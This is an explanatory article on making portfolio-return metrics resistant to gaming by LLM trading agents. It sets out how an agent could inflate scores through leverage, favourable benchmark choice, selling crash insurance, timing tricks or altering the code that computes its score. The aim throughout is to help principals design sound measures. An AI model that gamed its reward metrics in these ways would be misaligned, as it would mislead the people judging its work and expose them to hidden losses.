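# Making portfolio returns and other continuous outcome metrics hard for an AI agent to game

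## What a continuous outcome metric is and when honest effort is the best strategy

A continuous outcome metric is a score computed from a measured result that can take any value on a scale, such as the return on a portfolio, the profit of a shop or the cost of running a warehouse. The principal sets the metric and wants the result, and the agent, a person or an AI system, receives the score. Most of what economists know about this relation comes from fund managers, whose pay has depended on measured returns for decades. It now also holds between people and LLM trading agents, which are programs that use a large language model to decide what to buy and sell and then send the orders to a broker or a simulator. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) counted 80 studies up to September 2026 in which such an agent placed orders and the researchers scored the resulting portfolio.

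A measured outcome is attractive as a score because it needs no human judge. Grading an agent's research memo takes an expert, who may prefer a well-written memo to a correct one, whereas comparing an account's value on two dates takes only subtraction. The score is also available often, about 250 times a year for a portfolio with daily prices, and is hard to dispute. Bailey, Richards and Tierney begin *Evaluating Portfolio Performance* by noting that investment decisions have "readily quantifiable consequences", though they qualify the claim that these lend themselves to dissection with "at least on the surface".

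*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) points out that a principal who judges an agent by a measure gives the agent an incentive to game it. Gaming means raising the score without improving the result the principal wants. Honest effort is work that does improve that result, such as finding information that leads to better investments.

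### The finance vocabulary

An account that starts the year at $100,000 and ends it at $112,000 has a return of 12%. If a safe government bill paid 4% over the same year (the risk-free rate), the account's excess return over that rate is 8 percentage points. A benchmark is the return that the principal subtracts before scoring. If the benchmark is a stock index that rose 10%, the excess return is 2 percentage points.

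Beta describes how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. With a beta of 1.2 it tends to rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%, and to fall in the same proportion. Alpha is the average return left after subtracting what the portfolio's known risk exposures would have earned. The index in the example beat the risk-free rate by 6 points, so a beta of 1.2 would have brought in 7.2 points with no skill at all, and only 0.8 of the account's 8 points remain as alpha. (One year gives a very rough estimate of it.)

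The standard deviation is the typical distance of returns from their average. If the account averages 12% a year with a standard deviation of 16%, and returns follow a bell curve, the annual return should fall between −4% and +28% in about two years out of three. The Sharpe ratio is the average excess return over the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. With a risk-free rate of 4%, it is (12 − 4) / 16 = 0.5.

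A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price up to a set date. A call on a share at $110 is worth $15 on that date if the share is at $125, and nothing if it is at $105. A put option is the right to sell, so a put at $90 is worth $20 if the share has dropped to $70. The seller of an option collects a fee at the start and owes any payoff at the end. Someone who regularly sells puts therefore collects small fees in most months and owes a large sum after a crash.

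### A good year for the index

Suppose the market rises 15%, borrowing costs 4%, and an agent is rewarded for raw return. If the agent spends the year reading company accounts and picks shares that beat the index by 3 points, it earns 18%. Without researching any company, it could instead borrow as much as it owns, put everything into an index fund, and earn 2 × 15% − 4% = 26%. If it borrowed twice what it owns, it would earn 37%.

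An agent that holds L dollars of the index for each dollar of its own earns L × m − (L − 1) × r, where m is the market's return and r is the cost of borrowing. Each further unit of L adds m − r, so as long as the agent expects the market to return more than borrowing costs, its expected score rises with every dollar it borrows, up to whatever limit the principal or the lender sets. If the market falls 15%, the principal loses 34% with an agent that doubled its position. Raw return also rewards research, since the stock-picker could borrow too and would then earn 32%. But the research takes work and adds 6 points to the leveraged portfolio, less than the 11 points that leverage adds to the index fund without any work.

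Some contests set almost exactly this incentive. In October 2025 the lab Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, in which six language models each traded $10,000 in perpetuals, contracts for betting on rising or falling prices with leverage. According to Nof1's post *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model had one goal, to maximise profit and loss. Nof1 showed the models their Sharpe ratios to discourage wild risks, but ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* ranks them by final account balance, from $12,231 for Qwen3 MAX down to $4,126 for GPT 5. The contest lasted just over two weeks, and Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck.

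Agents in commercial use show the same tendency. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) compared one fleet of agents with human retail traders over four days in August 2026. About 78% of the agents' new positions were bets on rising prices, against about 60% for the humans, and the agents' positions were four to five times as large relative to their accounts. Four days is too short a period to establish that a metric caused these differences. The fleet had also lost $217,000 since its start.

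### What "dominant" can mean when luck decides results

Game theorists call a strategy dominant if it does at least as well as every alternative whatever else happens. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true valuation is dominant. No investment strategy can be dominant, because returns depend partly on luck. An analyst may correctly establish that a company's profits will beat forecasts, buy the shares, and see the factory burn down the next morning, while a colleague who picked a stock at random does well. Even the same agent's returns vary by chance. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found that two runs of the same model over the same market period, differing only in random seed, ended with returns 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

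A principal can ask for dominance in expectation: for every belief P that the agent might hold about the market and every other strategy s open to it, the expected score of honest effort under P is at least the expected score of s under P. The condition covers every belief because a principal rarely knows what the agent thinks the market will do, and so cannot rely on a metric that works only for an agent with moderate expectations.

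This requirement breaks down into three conditions.

1. No effortless strategy has a positive expected score. An effortless strategy is one that anyone could follow using public information alone, such as holding an index fund with borrowed money.
2. Information of value to the principal raises the expected score.
3. The agent cannot change the measurement.

Without the ban on effortless scores, an agent can use leverage to multiply a gain that took no research. A strategy with an expected gain of one point has an expected gain of five at five times the size, and few research projects can match that. The principal also pays for something it could have bought on its own. *Calibrated Incentive Contracts* (Chassang, 2011) gives a reward that satisfies the ban. The reward is a fixed share of w − w⁰, where w is the wealth the agent's portfolio produced and w⁰ is the wealth that the best portfolio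 chosen on public information alone would have produced. If the agent knows nothing beyond the public information, no portfolio it picks can have a higher expected value than the one behind w⁰, so its expected reward is at most zero. This holds however returns behave over time, but it requires the right w⁰, which an index fund only approximates. An agent convinced that the market will rise 15% still expects to beat an index benchmark by borrowing and holding more of the index.

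A metric also has to reward information, because one that gave every agent a zero would pass that test and be worthless. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, states both requirements. Informed investors should be able to raise their score by departing from the benchmark, but uninformed investors should not. Chassang's reward also meets the requirement for informed agents. An agent with private information can always fall back on the public portfolio, so the information never lowers its expected reward, and raises it whenever it points to a better portfolio.

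Effort still has to be worth its cost to the agent. With $1 million under management and a 20% share, research that adds 2 points of return creates $20,000, of which the agent receives $4,000. The agent will do the research if it costs less than $4,000 but skip it if it costs $10,000, even though the principal would want it done. "Honest effort is dominant" therefore means that no form of gaming beats it, but the agent may still put in less effort than the principal wants. The words "of value to the principal" also matter, because an agent that remembers 2022 prices can score very well in a backtest (a test on past data) of that year, but that memory won't earn the principal any money.

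Even a perfect formula depends on recorded numbers, so an agent that can alter the record can raise its score without improving the result. *Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014) addresses this problem in finance, following scandals over foreign exchange rates and LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark. In both cases, the firms whose reports or trades determined the published rate could also profit from it. Rácz describes another method, return smoothing, in which a manager of rarely traded assets chooses convenient valuations to spread a loss over several reporting periods. This improves the Sharpe ratio by lowering the standard deviation while leaving the average return unchanged. An AI agent may also be able to alter the code that computes its score, which is one form of what AI researchers call reward hacking.

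Businesses outside finance seem to weigh similar considerations. Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2006), in *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives*, studied how car dealerships reward their managers and found that the dealerships put the most weight on measures with less risk, less distortion and less room for manipulation. Distortion corresponds roughly to a failure of the information condition, and manipulation to a failure of the measurement condition. The study is better evidence of what firms prefer than of whether their choices prevent gaming.

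### The metrics in published tests of AI trading agents

Tests of AI trading agents in 2025 and 2026 use a small set of metrics. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a test on live stock and prediction markets, uses cumulative return, Sharpe ratio, maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak), win rate and volatility (the standard deviation of returns). *EvolveTrade* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same five. Agent Market Arena, a live contest described in *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025), uses the same metrics except win rate. In *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, Rashid, Hong and colleagues (2026) call cumulative return, Sharpe ratio, win rate and the margin over buy-and-hold standard in the field. Each of the four most common metrics fails at least one condition.

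| Metric | Result of a strategy without effort | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative return | +46.88% in two months from holding Tesla, in the test by Qian and colleagues | No positive expected score without effort |
| Sharpe ratio | 8.22 (annualised) from holding an S&P 500 fund in September 2025, in the test by Kim and colleagues | No positive expected score without effort |
| Maximum drawdown | 0, the best possible value, from never trading, in the test by Rashid and colleagues | Valuable information raises the score |
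| Win rate | 65% of days from the same S&P 500 fund, in the test by Kim and colleagues | Valuable information raises the score |

The return and Sharpe ratio in the table are positive because Tesla and the index had good months, and a bad month would have made both negative. Both metrics still fail in expectation, because stocks pay a risk premium, an extra average return for bearing risk, so the expected return and Sharpe ratio from holding them are positive. Agent Market Arena makes the Sharpe ratio even easier to game by setting the risk-free rate to zero. Where idle cash earns interest, an agent can then get a very large Sharpe ratio by holding only government bills, since their return is positive and barely varies. The Sharpe ratio also rewards selling insurance against rare crashes until a crash comes.

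An agent that holds only cash has a perfect drawdown score, and nothing it could learn about a company would improve that score. *StockBench* (2025) nevertheless ranks agents on a composite of return, maximum drawdown and the Sortino ratio, which is similar to the Sharpe ratio but counts only downward swings. All its agents had smaller drawdowns than the buy-and-hold baseline, and *StockBench* takes this as a sign that they manage risk well. But they may simply have kept some of their money out of stocks. Wang's agents also lost less than the index in the falling market of 2022, and they did so by keeping, on average, only 44% of their money in stocks. Applying this explanation to *StockBench* is a guess, since the models and the months differ, but readers can't tell from the composite whether an agent managed risk well or just held cash.

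The win rate ignores the size of wins and losses. An agent that gains $1 on each of nine trades and loses $20 on the tenth has a win rate of 90% and is down $11. Information that would have prevented the tenth trade is worth $20, more than the other nine trades earned together, but it would raise the win rate only from 90% to 100%. Rashid and colleagues define the win rate as the share of executed trades that closed at a profit. If a losing position counts only when the agent closes it, the agent can also raise its win rate by leaving losing positions open, and then the measurement condition fails too.

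That condition is hard to check from a list of metrics, because it depends on the simulator. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats the price, timing and costs that a simulator assigns to each order as part of what a test measures. Costs are the clearest example. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, reviewed 75 published trading tests and found that 51% deducted no trading costs. In such a test, every additional trade can widen the gap between the recorded return and the money a real account would hold. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, cite a reproduction of one well-known system whose Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.22 after costs.

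Zhang also found that 63% of the tests report a buy-and-hold or index baseline. This helps readers, but the baseline isn't part of the score, so an agent trained or ranked on the score still gains just as much from market exposure. Some tests do subtract a baseline from the agent's return. Rashid and colleagues report "alpha" as the agent's return minus that of holding the same asset, with no adjustment for beta. In their backtest on Bitcoin, which fell 31.5%, never trading earned an alpha of +31.5 points by this definition. Random trading earned +113, and their own agent earned +54. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a test on Chinese stocks, includes the information ratio, which divides the average daily return in excess of the CSI 300 index by the standard deviation of that excess.

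Wang also estimated what each agent would have earned solely from its exposures to the market and to styles of stock, such as growth companies or recent winners. These exposures accounted for a median of 78% of the return across 91 runs, and Wang could not distinguish any run's alpha from zero. Larger models may do better than the six small or mid-size ones tested, but cumulative return alone would not show whether they did.

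## Subtracting the return that takes no effort

An agent can beat an index in a good year without doing any research by holding an index fund with borrowed money. To remove that gain from the score, the principal has to subtract what an uninformed investor would have earned with the same exposure to the market. The principal decides which portfolios such an investor could have held, estimates how strongly the agent's portfolio moves with each, subtracts what those exposures earned, and scores the rest.

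With one reference portfolio, the market index, the estimate comes from the equation

R − r = α + β × (m − r) + e

where R is the agent's return on a given day, r is the risk-free rate, m is the index's return, and e is whatever remains that day. On a chart with the index's excess return over the risk-free rate on the horizontal axis and the agent's on the vertical axis, each day is one point. A regression finds the straight line that fits the points best. The slope of the line is beta, and its height where the index's excess return is zero is alpha. Alpha therefore equals the agent's average excess return minus beta times the index's average excess return.

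The table below applies this to three portfolios in a year when the index gains 10% and a year when it loses 10%. The risk-free rate is 4%, and each stock-picker's research adds 1 percentage point a year.

| Portfolio | Return (index +10% / −10%) | Return minus the index | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveraged index fund, beta 1.5 | +13% / −17% | +3 / −7 | 0 / 0 |
| Stock-picker, beta 1.5 | +14% / −16% | +4 / −6 | +1 / +1 |
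| Stock-picker, beta 0.5 | +8% / −2% | −2 / +8 | +1 / +1 |

In the good year, the stock-picker with a beta of 1.5 has an excess return of 14 − 4 = 10 points. Market exposure accounts for 1.5 × (10 − 4) = 9 of those points, which leaves 1. In the bad year, the excess return is −20 and market exposure accounts for −21, which again leaves 1. Subtracting only the index return gives the same research a score of +4 in the good year and −6 in the bad year, and the cautious stock-picker's scores show the opposite pattern. LLM agents tend to resemble the cautious stock-picker. The market betas of Wang's 91 runs were between 0.01 and 0.90, so comparing those agents only with the index overstates their skill in a bear market and understates it in a rally.

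The leveraged fund scores zero in both years. An agent certain the market will rise therefore gains nothing by borrowing more, provided its exposure stays constant and the principal measures that exposure correctly. Leverage still multiplies any existing alpha, so doubling a portfolio with an alpha of 1 point gives an alpha of 2 points. An agent therefore has a reason to take large positions only if it has found a source of alpha, or believes it has.

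### Zero for every uninformed portfolio

In 1996 Chen and Knez set out the minimal conditions that an admissible performance measure should satisfy. Ahn, Cao and Chrétien (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Measurement*, call one of them perhaps the most substantial: the measure must assign zero performance to every passive portfolio that an uninformed investor can build. They write the score of a fund as

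E[M × x] − 1

where x is what one dollar in the fund pays out at the end of the period and E is the expected value. M, the stochastic discount factor, gives the value of a dollar in each possible state of the world. It is higher in a crash, when most investors are poor, than in a boom. The evaluator chooses M so that E[M × x] is exactly 1 for each reference portfolio. Every mix of reference portfolios is then also worth 1 per dollar and scores zero.

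Alpha from a regression on the index meets this condition for any fixed mix of the index and government bills. It may not meet it for other investments an uninformed investor can buy, such as a fund of small companies. Finance researchers call this the "bad model" problem, and using more reference portfolios reduces it.

Even a longer list does not produce a single correct score if the world can turn out in more ways than there are reference portfolios. Infinitely many versions of M then price all the references correctly but give the fund different scores. Ahn and colleagues computed the highest and lowest admissible scores for 320 US equity funds, using monthly data from 1984 to 1997. The highest score was negative for 55 funds, and the lowest was positive for 8. For the remaining 80% or so, the choice of measure determined whether the score was positive or negative. A principal should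 therefore fix the measure before the agent starts trading, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can often choose whether the agent appears to have done well.

### Premiums the benchmark leaves out

Suppose small companies earn 2 points a year more than their exposure to the index explains, and the benchmark contains only the index. An agent with an exposure of 0.5 to that extra return then has an expected alpha of 1 point, as much as the stock-pickers in the table earned from research. An agent with an exposure of 1 has an expected alpha of 2 points. This alpha takes no effort and grows in proportion to the exposure, so an agent that maximises alpha will take as much exposure as it is allowed.

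The remedy is to add the missing portfolio to the regression:

R − r = α + β₁F₁ + β₂F₂ + … + βₖFₖ + e

Each F is the return of a factor, usually one group of stocks minus another, and each β is the agent's exposure to that factor. *Selecting and Testing Asset Pricing Models* (2026) lists the standard sets of factors. The oldest contains only the market. Fama and French added size (small companies minus large ones) and value (stocks with low prices relative to book value minus those with high prices) in 1993. They added profitability and investment in 2015, and momentum (recent winners minus recent losers) in 2018.

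Leaving a single factor, such as momentum, out of the benchmark can change the estimated alpha a lot. *Overshooting the Coordinate* (2026) ranked stocks every month by their returns over eleven earlier months and estimated how alpha changes along the ranking. With Fama and French's three factors, the estimate was +92.6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Adding a momentum factor moved it to −7.1. A model that instead had factors for investment, profitability and expected growth gave +3.3. A benchmark therefore doesn't need a separate factor for every premium, as long as its factors together account for that premium.

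Adding factors to the regression can also shrink results that look like skill. In *Active Portfolio Management in Concentrated Equity Markets* (2026), the alphas of two dynamic strategies fell to 1.46% and 1.13% a year once the regression included profitability and investment factors, and neither was significantly different from zero.

Stocks are the easy case because their factor returns are public. An agent allowed to hold rarely traded assets can earn an extra return for tying up money. The recorded prices of these assets also lag behind the market, so the agent's beta looks too low and part of its market return looks like alpha. An agent that sells options collects a premium for insuring other investors, and the standard stock models have no factor for that premium.

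The returns that count as effortless also change over time. Discovering the gains from buying recent winners took original research before Jegadeesh and Titman published the effect in 1993. Today an investor can buy a fund that does this. A principal who could get that exposure cheaply has no reason to pay an agent for rediscovering it. But if the agent found a pattern first and nobody else was selling it, a benchmark that includes the pattern subtracts return that the agent earned through real work.

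In a backtest, the list of permitted stocks can produce a return that takes no skill. Wang's agents chose among 56 companies that are large today. An equal-weighted portfolio of those stocks returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, because the list contains companies that stayed large, and no uninformed investor could have identified them in January 2020. The fair comparison for an agent restricted to this list is a random choice from the same list. Wang made this comparison by replacing the stock in each buy or sell decision with a random stock from the same sector on the same day. The agents' average percentile against these random decisions was 54, where no skill gives 50. *Benchmarking Money Manager Performance* (2009) mentions a similar alternative to regression, which compares a manager with a passive portfolio of stocks of similar size and book-to-market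 ratio.

### When exposures change

The regression assumes a constant beta, so it can badly misjudge an agent that times the market. Suppose an agent correctly forecasts two quarters, holding a beta of 2 when the index earns 12 points over the risk-free rate and a beta of 1 when it earns 2. The agent's excess returns are 24 and 2 points, or 13 on average. A constant beta of 1.5 would have averaged 10.5, so the forecasts added 2.5 points a quarter. But the regression line through the two points has a slope of 22 / 10 = 2.2, which gives the agent a negative alpha of 2 − 2.2 × 2 = −2.4 points.

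The error depends on how the market moved. If the index had gained 10 points and then lost 10, and the agent had held betas of 1.5 and then 0.5, its alpha would have been +5, exactly what the timing was worth.

A principal with a log of the agent's positions, which most AI trading tests keep, can do better by calculating beta from the holdings every day. With βₜ for the beta on day t, β̄ for its average, and mₜ for the index's excess return, the return from market exposure splits into two parts:

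Σ βₜmₜ = β̄ × Σ mₜ + Σ (βₜ − β̄) × mₜ

An agent with no information can still earn the last term, the return from timing. Suppose the index gains or loses 10 points in each of two months with equal probability. The agent starts with a beta of 1, sells everything after a gain, and doubles its position after a loss. If the market reverses in the second month, the agent earns 10 points while the index ends flat, so its timing score is +10. If the market moves the same way in both months, the timing score is 0. The agent's expected timing score is therefore 5 points, although its expected return is zero.

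The trick works because the agent's later trades change the average that the principal judges it against. Fixing the baseline beta in advance prevents this, but then an agent that holds more than the baseline earns the market's risk premium without effort. The principal can also subtract all of βₜmₜ every day. Every bet on the market, informed or not, then has an expected score of zero. This is no loss if the agent is supposed to pick stocks. A principal who wants market timing has to accept that the agent will earn some score without effort, or find another way to reward forecasts.

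Timing probably affected Wang's results for 2020. Stocks made up 69% of the agents' portfolios on average when the market peaked on 19 February, 14% when it bottomed out on 23 March, and still only 42% at the end of June, when most of the recovery was over. One beta for the whole year cannot describe a portfolio that changes this much. The average alpha that year, −8.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna and −9.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, may therefore reflect bad timing more than bad stock-picking. When Wang kept the daily weights of all the runs and replaced each holding with a random stock from the same sector, the agents' actual returns ranked at the 48th percentile on average. That comparison covers all three market periods, so it does not settle the matter for 2020, but it suggests that these agents lost more through their timing than through their choice of stocks.

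### Benchmarks chosen by the person being judged

Mutual funds in the United States name a benchmark index in their prospectus, the document that describes the fund to investors. *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry* (Sensoy, 2009) found that almost one-third of actively managed, diversified US stock funds named an index that did not match their actual style, meaning the size of the companies they held and whether they held value or growth stocks. A fund's performance relative to its named index helped predict how much new money it received, even after Sensoy controlled for measures that fitted the fund's style better. Investors were in effect rewarding funds for their choice of comparison, and Sensoy reads the mismatches as a strategy to attract money. The share of mismatched funds may have changed since, because a later study summarised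 by Alpha Architect describes mismatching as high at the beginning of its sample.

An index that matches a fund's style can also be easy to beat. According to Advisor Perspectives' *How Mutual Funds Mislead Investors* (2021), the Russell 2000 index of small companies returned 9.76% a year from January 1994 to June 2021, while the S&P SmallCap 600 returned 11.2%. A small-company fund that made 10.5% a year could report that it beat its benchmark by 0.7 percentage points or trailed it by 0.7, depending on which index it chose.

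Funds can even change their benchmark index after the results are in. US rules let a fund that does this compare its past returns with those of the new index. In *Moving the Goalposts?*, Mullally and Rossi (2025) collected benchmark changes by hand from prospectuses. (An earlier version of the study covered actively managed funds from 2006 to 2018, according to The Evidence-Based Investor.) They found that funds added indexes with lower past returns and dropped indexes with higher ones, which made their own records look materially better. Funds were more likely to do this if they had high fees, were sold through brokers, or had performed poorly and were losing money to withdrawals, and they attracted additional money afterwards. In *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance*, Mullally and Rossi propose that regulators consider allowing a fund to compare past returns only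 with the indexes it named at the time.

The same rule would suit tests of AI agents, whose developers usually choose the baseline. That choice can greatly affect the reported margin even when nobody intends to mislead. In the live contest that Rashid and colleagues entered in 2026, their agent made 13.51% trading Tesla over 33 trading days while the stock lost 14.7%, and they report the difference of about 28 points as its margin over buy-and-hold. Someone who bet against Tesla on the first day and then did nothing would have gained roughly 14.7%, beating buy-and-hold by about 29 points. We therefore can't tell from a comparison with buy-and-hold whether the agent traded skilfully, though it may well have.

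### An account that beat the index without its language model

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which language models report on company news and the economy, and fixed rules turn the reports into a portfolio. Its paper account, which trades simulated money through a real broker, returned 34.5% from 11 March to 28 August 2026, while SPY returned 14.4%.

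The account earned that return without any judgement from a language model. For the whole period it ran on deterministic fallbacks, Jia and colleagues' term for fixed rules that replace the models' reports. The system ranked about 160 stocks by their returns over the past one and three months and aimed to hold the top ten.

Such a portfolio is a concentrated bet on momentum, and the study didn't include a factor regression, so we can't tell how much of the lead came from momentum or market exposure. The account's largest fall from a peak was 26.8%, against 6.3% for SPY, and its Sharpe ratio was 1.46, against 2.10. Leveraging SPY up to the account's volatility, which takes no effort, would have produced an average return about 44% higher than the account's (2.10 / 1.46 = 1.44), before borrowing costs.

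Holding the stocks from the first day of trading would have earned 18.5%, so most of the lead over SPY came later, from changes in the stocks, their weights and the amount invested. Jia and colleagues note that they cannot separate the effects of these changes. Chance may also have played a large part. In a simulation of the same rules on past data, the return was 56.4%, but it rose to 72.0% when they delayed every assessment by one trading session. Older information should not normally improve returns, so the difference gives some idea of how much a ten-stock portfolio's return can vary by chance.

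In the simulations, a rule that always kept 5% in cash and used no language model returned 59.0%. The return was 55.5% with the language models' reports as advice, and 58.7% when a model's recommendation set the cash reserve. The model recommended the same action, which meant keeping 5% in cash, on 113 of 117 days. Reports on company news could hardly have mattered in this design, because momentum alone decided which stocks to buy.

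### What remains of AI portfolios' returns after adjustment

Most factor-adjusted results for language models are close to zero. Wang's regression used four factors built from the test's own price data: the market, small companies minus SPY, the Nasdaq 100 minus SPY as a measure of growth, and momentum within the stock list. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. The largest t-statistic (alpha divided by its standard error) of any run was 1.79 in absolute value, below the usual threshold of about 2. A single run is weak evidence, because one year of data leaves a standard error of about 7.2 points, and alpha would have to be about 14% to be statistically significant. The average over all runs is more informative, and it makes an alpha much above zero unlikely.

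*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) split the returns of two published agents into alpha and beta and found no significant alpha for either (all p-values were above 0.34). In *From Knowing to Doing*, even the worst agents earned at least 11% from their exposure to stock styles.

A language model can also supply a signal for a portfolio without making the trades. *Supply Chain Propagation of Textual Signals* (2026) scored companies using language-model embeddings (numerical summaries of text), then bought the fifth of companies with the lowest scores and sold short the fifth with the highest. From 2011 to 2025, this portfolio had an alpha of 2.14% a year after adjusting for five factors, with a t-statistic of 0.92. A version that passed the scores along supply-chain links had an alpha of 7.27% a year and a t-statistic of 2.30. The five factors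 do not include momentum, so part of the 7.27% could be a momentum premium.

*Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026) provides the best evidence for skill. From April 2025, Chen and Pu had a language model search the web every day and rate each stock in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies. The model rated the stocks before the next day's trading, so its ratings could not have been based on the outcomes. A portfolio of the 20 top-rated stocks, updated every morning, gained about 50% by January 2026, against about 26% for the index. The 20 lowest-rated stocks did not do significantly worse than their exposures implied, so any skill the model had was in picking winners.

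The top portfolio still has a positive alpha after adjusting for six factors, but its size is uncertain. Chen and Pu report 0.184% a day with a t-statistic of 2.46 in their text, but 0.334% and 2.96 in their tables, which cover only 158 trading days. The tables also show a market beta of 0.35 for the top stocks and 0.65 for the bottom ones, both low for shares in large companies. This may be because Chen and Pu measure the portfolio from one morning's opening price to the next, whereas the widely used daily factor returns run from close to close. If they did not realign the two, part of each market move falls on different days in the portfolio and factor returns, which makes the estimated beta too low. Their figures imply that the market earned about 0.15% a day over the risk-free rate. If the true beta were 1, alpha would therefore be roughly 0.1 percentage points a day lower, leaving about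 0.09% a day using the smaller estimate or 0.24% using the larger.

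## Adjusting for risk without rewarding hidden losses

A regression on the market and a few factors shows how a portfolio usually moves. Both the regression and the Sharpe ratio can miss a loss that comes once in ten years, so an agent that sells crash insurance looks skilled on both measures until a crash comes. The principal needs a risk adjustment that does not reward an agent for taking tail risk, which is a small chance of a very large loss.

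### How a high return lowers the Sharpe ratio

The standard deviation counts a year far above the average as heavily as a year far below it. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) showed how much this matters by giving an imaginary analyst perfect foresight. At the start of each year from 1981 to 1999, the analyst knows which half of the companies in every industry will do better, buys those and sells the others short (borrowing shares to sell and buying them back later). With equal money in each industry, this strategy earns between 46% and 101% a year. But its average return of 64% comes with a standard deviation of 15%, so its Sharpe ratio is only 4.26. For utilities alone, the ratio is 2.54. A ratio from a single month also means little, since the S&P 500 fund in the test by Kim and colleagues had an annualised ratio of 8.22 in September 2025, almost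 twice that of the perfect analyst.

The analyst's returns vary only between very good years and extraordinary ones. If the analyst had given away everything above 46% each year, the standard deviation would have been zero and the Sharpe ratio infinite. Real strategies have losing years, so they can't make the ratio infinite this way, but giving up their highest returns usually still raises it. An agent with access to an options market can sell those returns to other investors instead of giving them away.

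### The portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio

To find the upper limit, Goetzmann and colleagues let the agent buy or sell a separate claim on every possible outcome. Each outcome has a true probability p and a risk-neutral probability p̂, which is the probability implied by market prices. For example, if a claim that pays $1 in a crash costs 20 cents, then p̂ for the crash is 20%, ignoring interest. Investors pay extra for money that arrives when they are poor, so p̂ is usually above p for a crash and below it for a boom.

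Leverage multiplies the average excess return and the standard deviation equally, so it leaves the ratio unchanged. We can therefore fix the average at some value x̄ and look for the portfolio with the smallest standard deviation, among all those that market prices allow. The solution has the excess return

x = x̄ + (x̄ / S²) × (1 − p̂/p)

in each outcome, where S is the highest possible Sharpe ratio:

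S² = E[(p̂/p)²] − 1

The squared maximum is the expected squared ratio of risk-neutral to true probability, minus one. A made-up market with three outcomes illustrates the formulas.

| | Boom | Ordinary year | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability p | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Risk-neutral probability p̂ | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| p̂/p | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| Excess return of the index | +30% | 0% | −30% |
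| Excess return of the highest-Sharpe portfolio | +21% | +6% | −39% |

The expected squared ratio is 0.3 × 0.44 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.133, so the highest possible Sharpe ratio is √0.133, or 0.365. The index has an average excess return of 6% and a standard deviation of 18%, so its Sharpe ratio is 0.333. The other portfolio has the same average excess return but a standard deviation of 16.4%, so its Sharpe ratio is higher.

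An agent can build this portfolio with one option. It borrows enough to hold 1.5 times its money in the index, and sells a call option that pays the buyer whatever the index earns above the risk-free rate. The call pays 30 points in a boom, and market prices imply a 20% probability of a boom, so the buyer pays 6 points for it. In a boom, the agent earns 45 points from the index, pays out 30 and keeps the fee of 6, which makes 21. It earns only the fee in an ordinary year, and in a crash it loses 45 − 6 = 39 points. Compared with holding the index, the agent gives up 9 points in a boom, gains 6 in an ordinary year and loses 9 more in a crash. This exchange raises the Sharpe ratio because returns far above the average count against the ratio as much as returns far below. The crash is also the outcome that other investors pay the most to insure against, relative to its true probability.

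This portfolio also has a positive alpha, although the agent has done no research. A regression on the index gives a beta of 0.83, so market exposure accounts for 0.83 × 6 = 5 points of the average return, and the remaining 1 point is alpha. The information ratio, which some tests of AI traders report, is no safer. Goetzmann and colleagues show that adding the excess returns of the highest-Sharpe portfolio to those of the benchmark produces an information ratio equal to that portfolio's Sharpe ratio.

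They also worked out more realistic numbers, for an index with an expected return of 15%, a volatility of 15% and a risk-free rate of 5%. If returns follow a lognormal distribution (the standard assumption in option pricing), then

S² = exp[(μ − r)² × T / σ²] − 1

where μ is the expected return, r the risk-free rate, σ the volatility and T the length in years of the period over which each return is measured. With annual returns, the index has a Sharpe ratio of 0.631 and the maximum is 0.748. By selling 0.843 call options for each unit of the index, at a strike price about 1% above the starting level, the agent reaches 0.731. Using two options, it reaches 0.743, by selling 0.77 calls with a strike price 12% above the starting level and 2.58 puts with a strike price 12% below. A principal who mistook the maximum for skill would credit the agent with about 2 points of extra return a year.

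Shorter periods leave less to gain. With monthly returns, the same index has a ratio of 0.192 and the maximum is 0.194. Shorter periods also limit the damage to the principal. Goetzmann and colleagues calculate that a fund with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.6 would give up about 5% of its average return to maximise the monthly ratio, but more than 60% if the principal used annual returns. But all these figures are for the true ratio, which weights crashes by their actual probability. A principal sees only the ratio over a few years of returns, which can be far higher than the true ratio if no crash occurred in those years.

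### More leverage after a bad start

An agent can also raise its Sharpe ratio by changing its leverage halfway. Suppose its average excess return so far is x̄ₕ, with a Sharpe ratio of Sₕ, and the highest ratio it can get from now on is S. To maximise the ratio for the whole period, it should aim for a future average of

x̄ₕ × (1 + 1/Sₕ²) / (1 + 1/S²)

if x̄ₕ is positive. Take S = 0.6 and a past standard deviation of 15%. After an average of 14%, the agent should take enough risk to expect about 8%. After an average of 2%, it should aim for about 30%. If its average so far is negative, it should use as much leverage as it can get.

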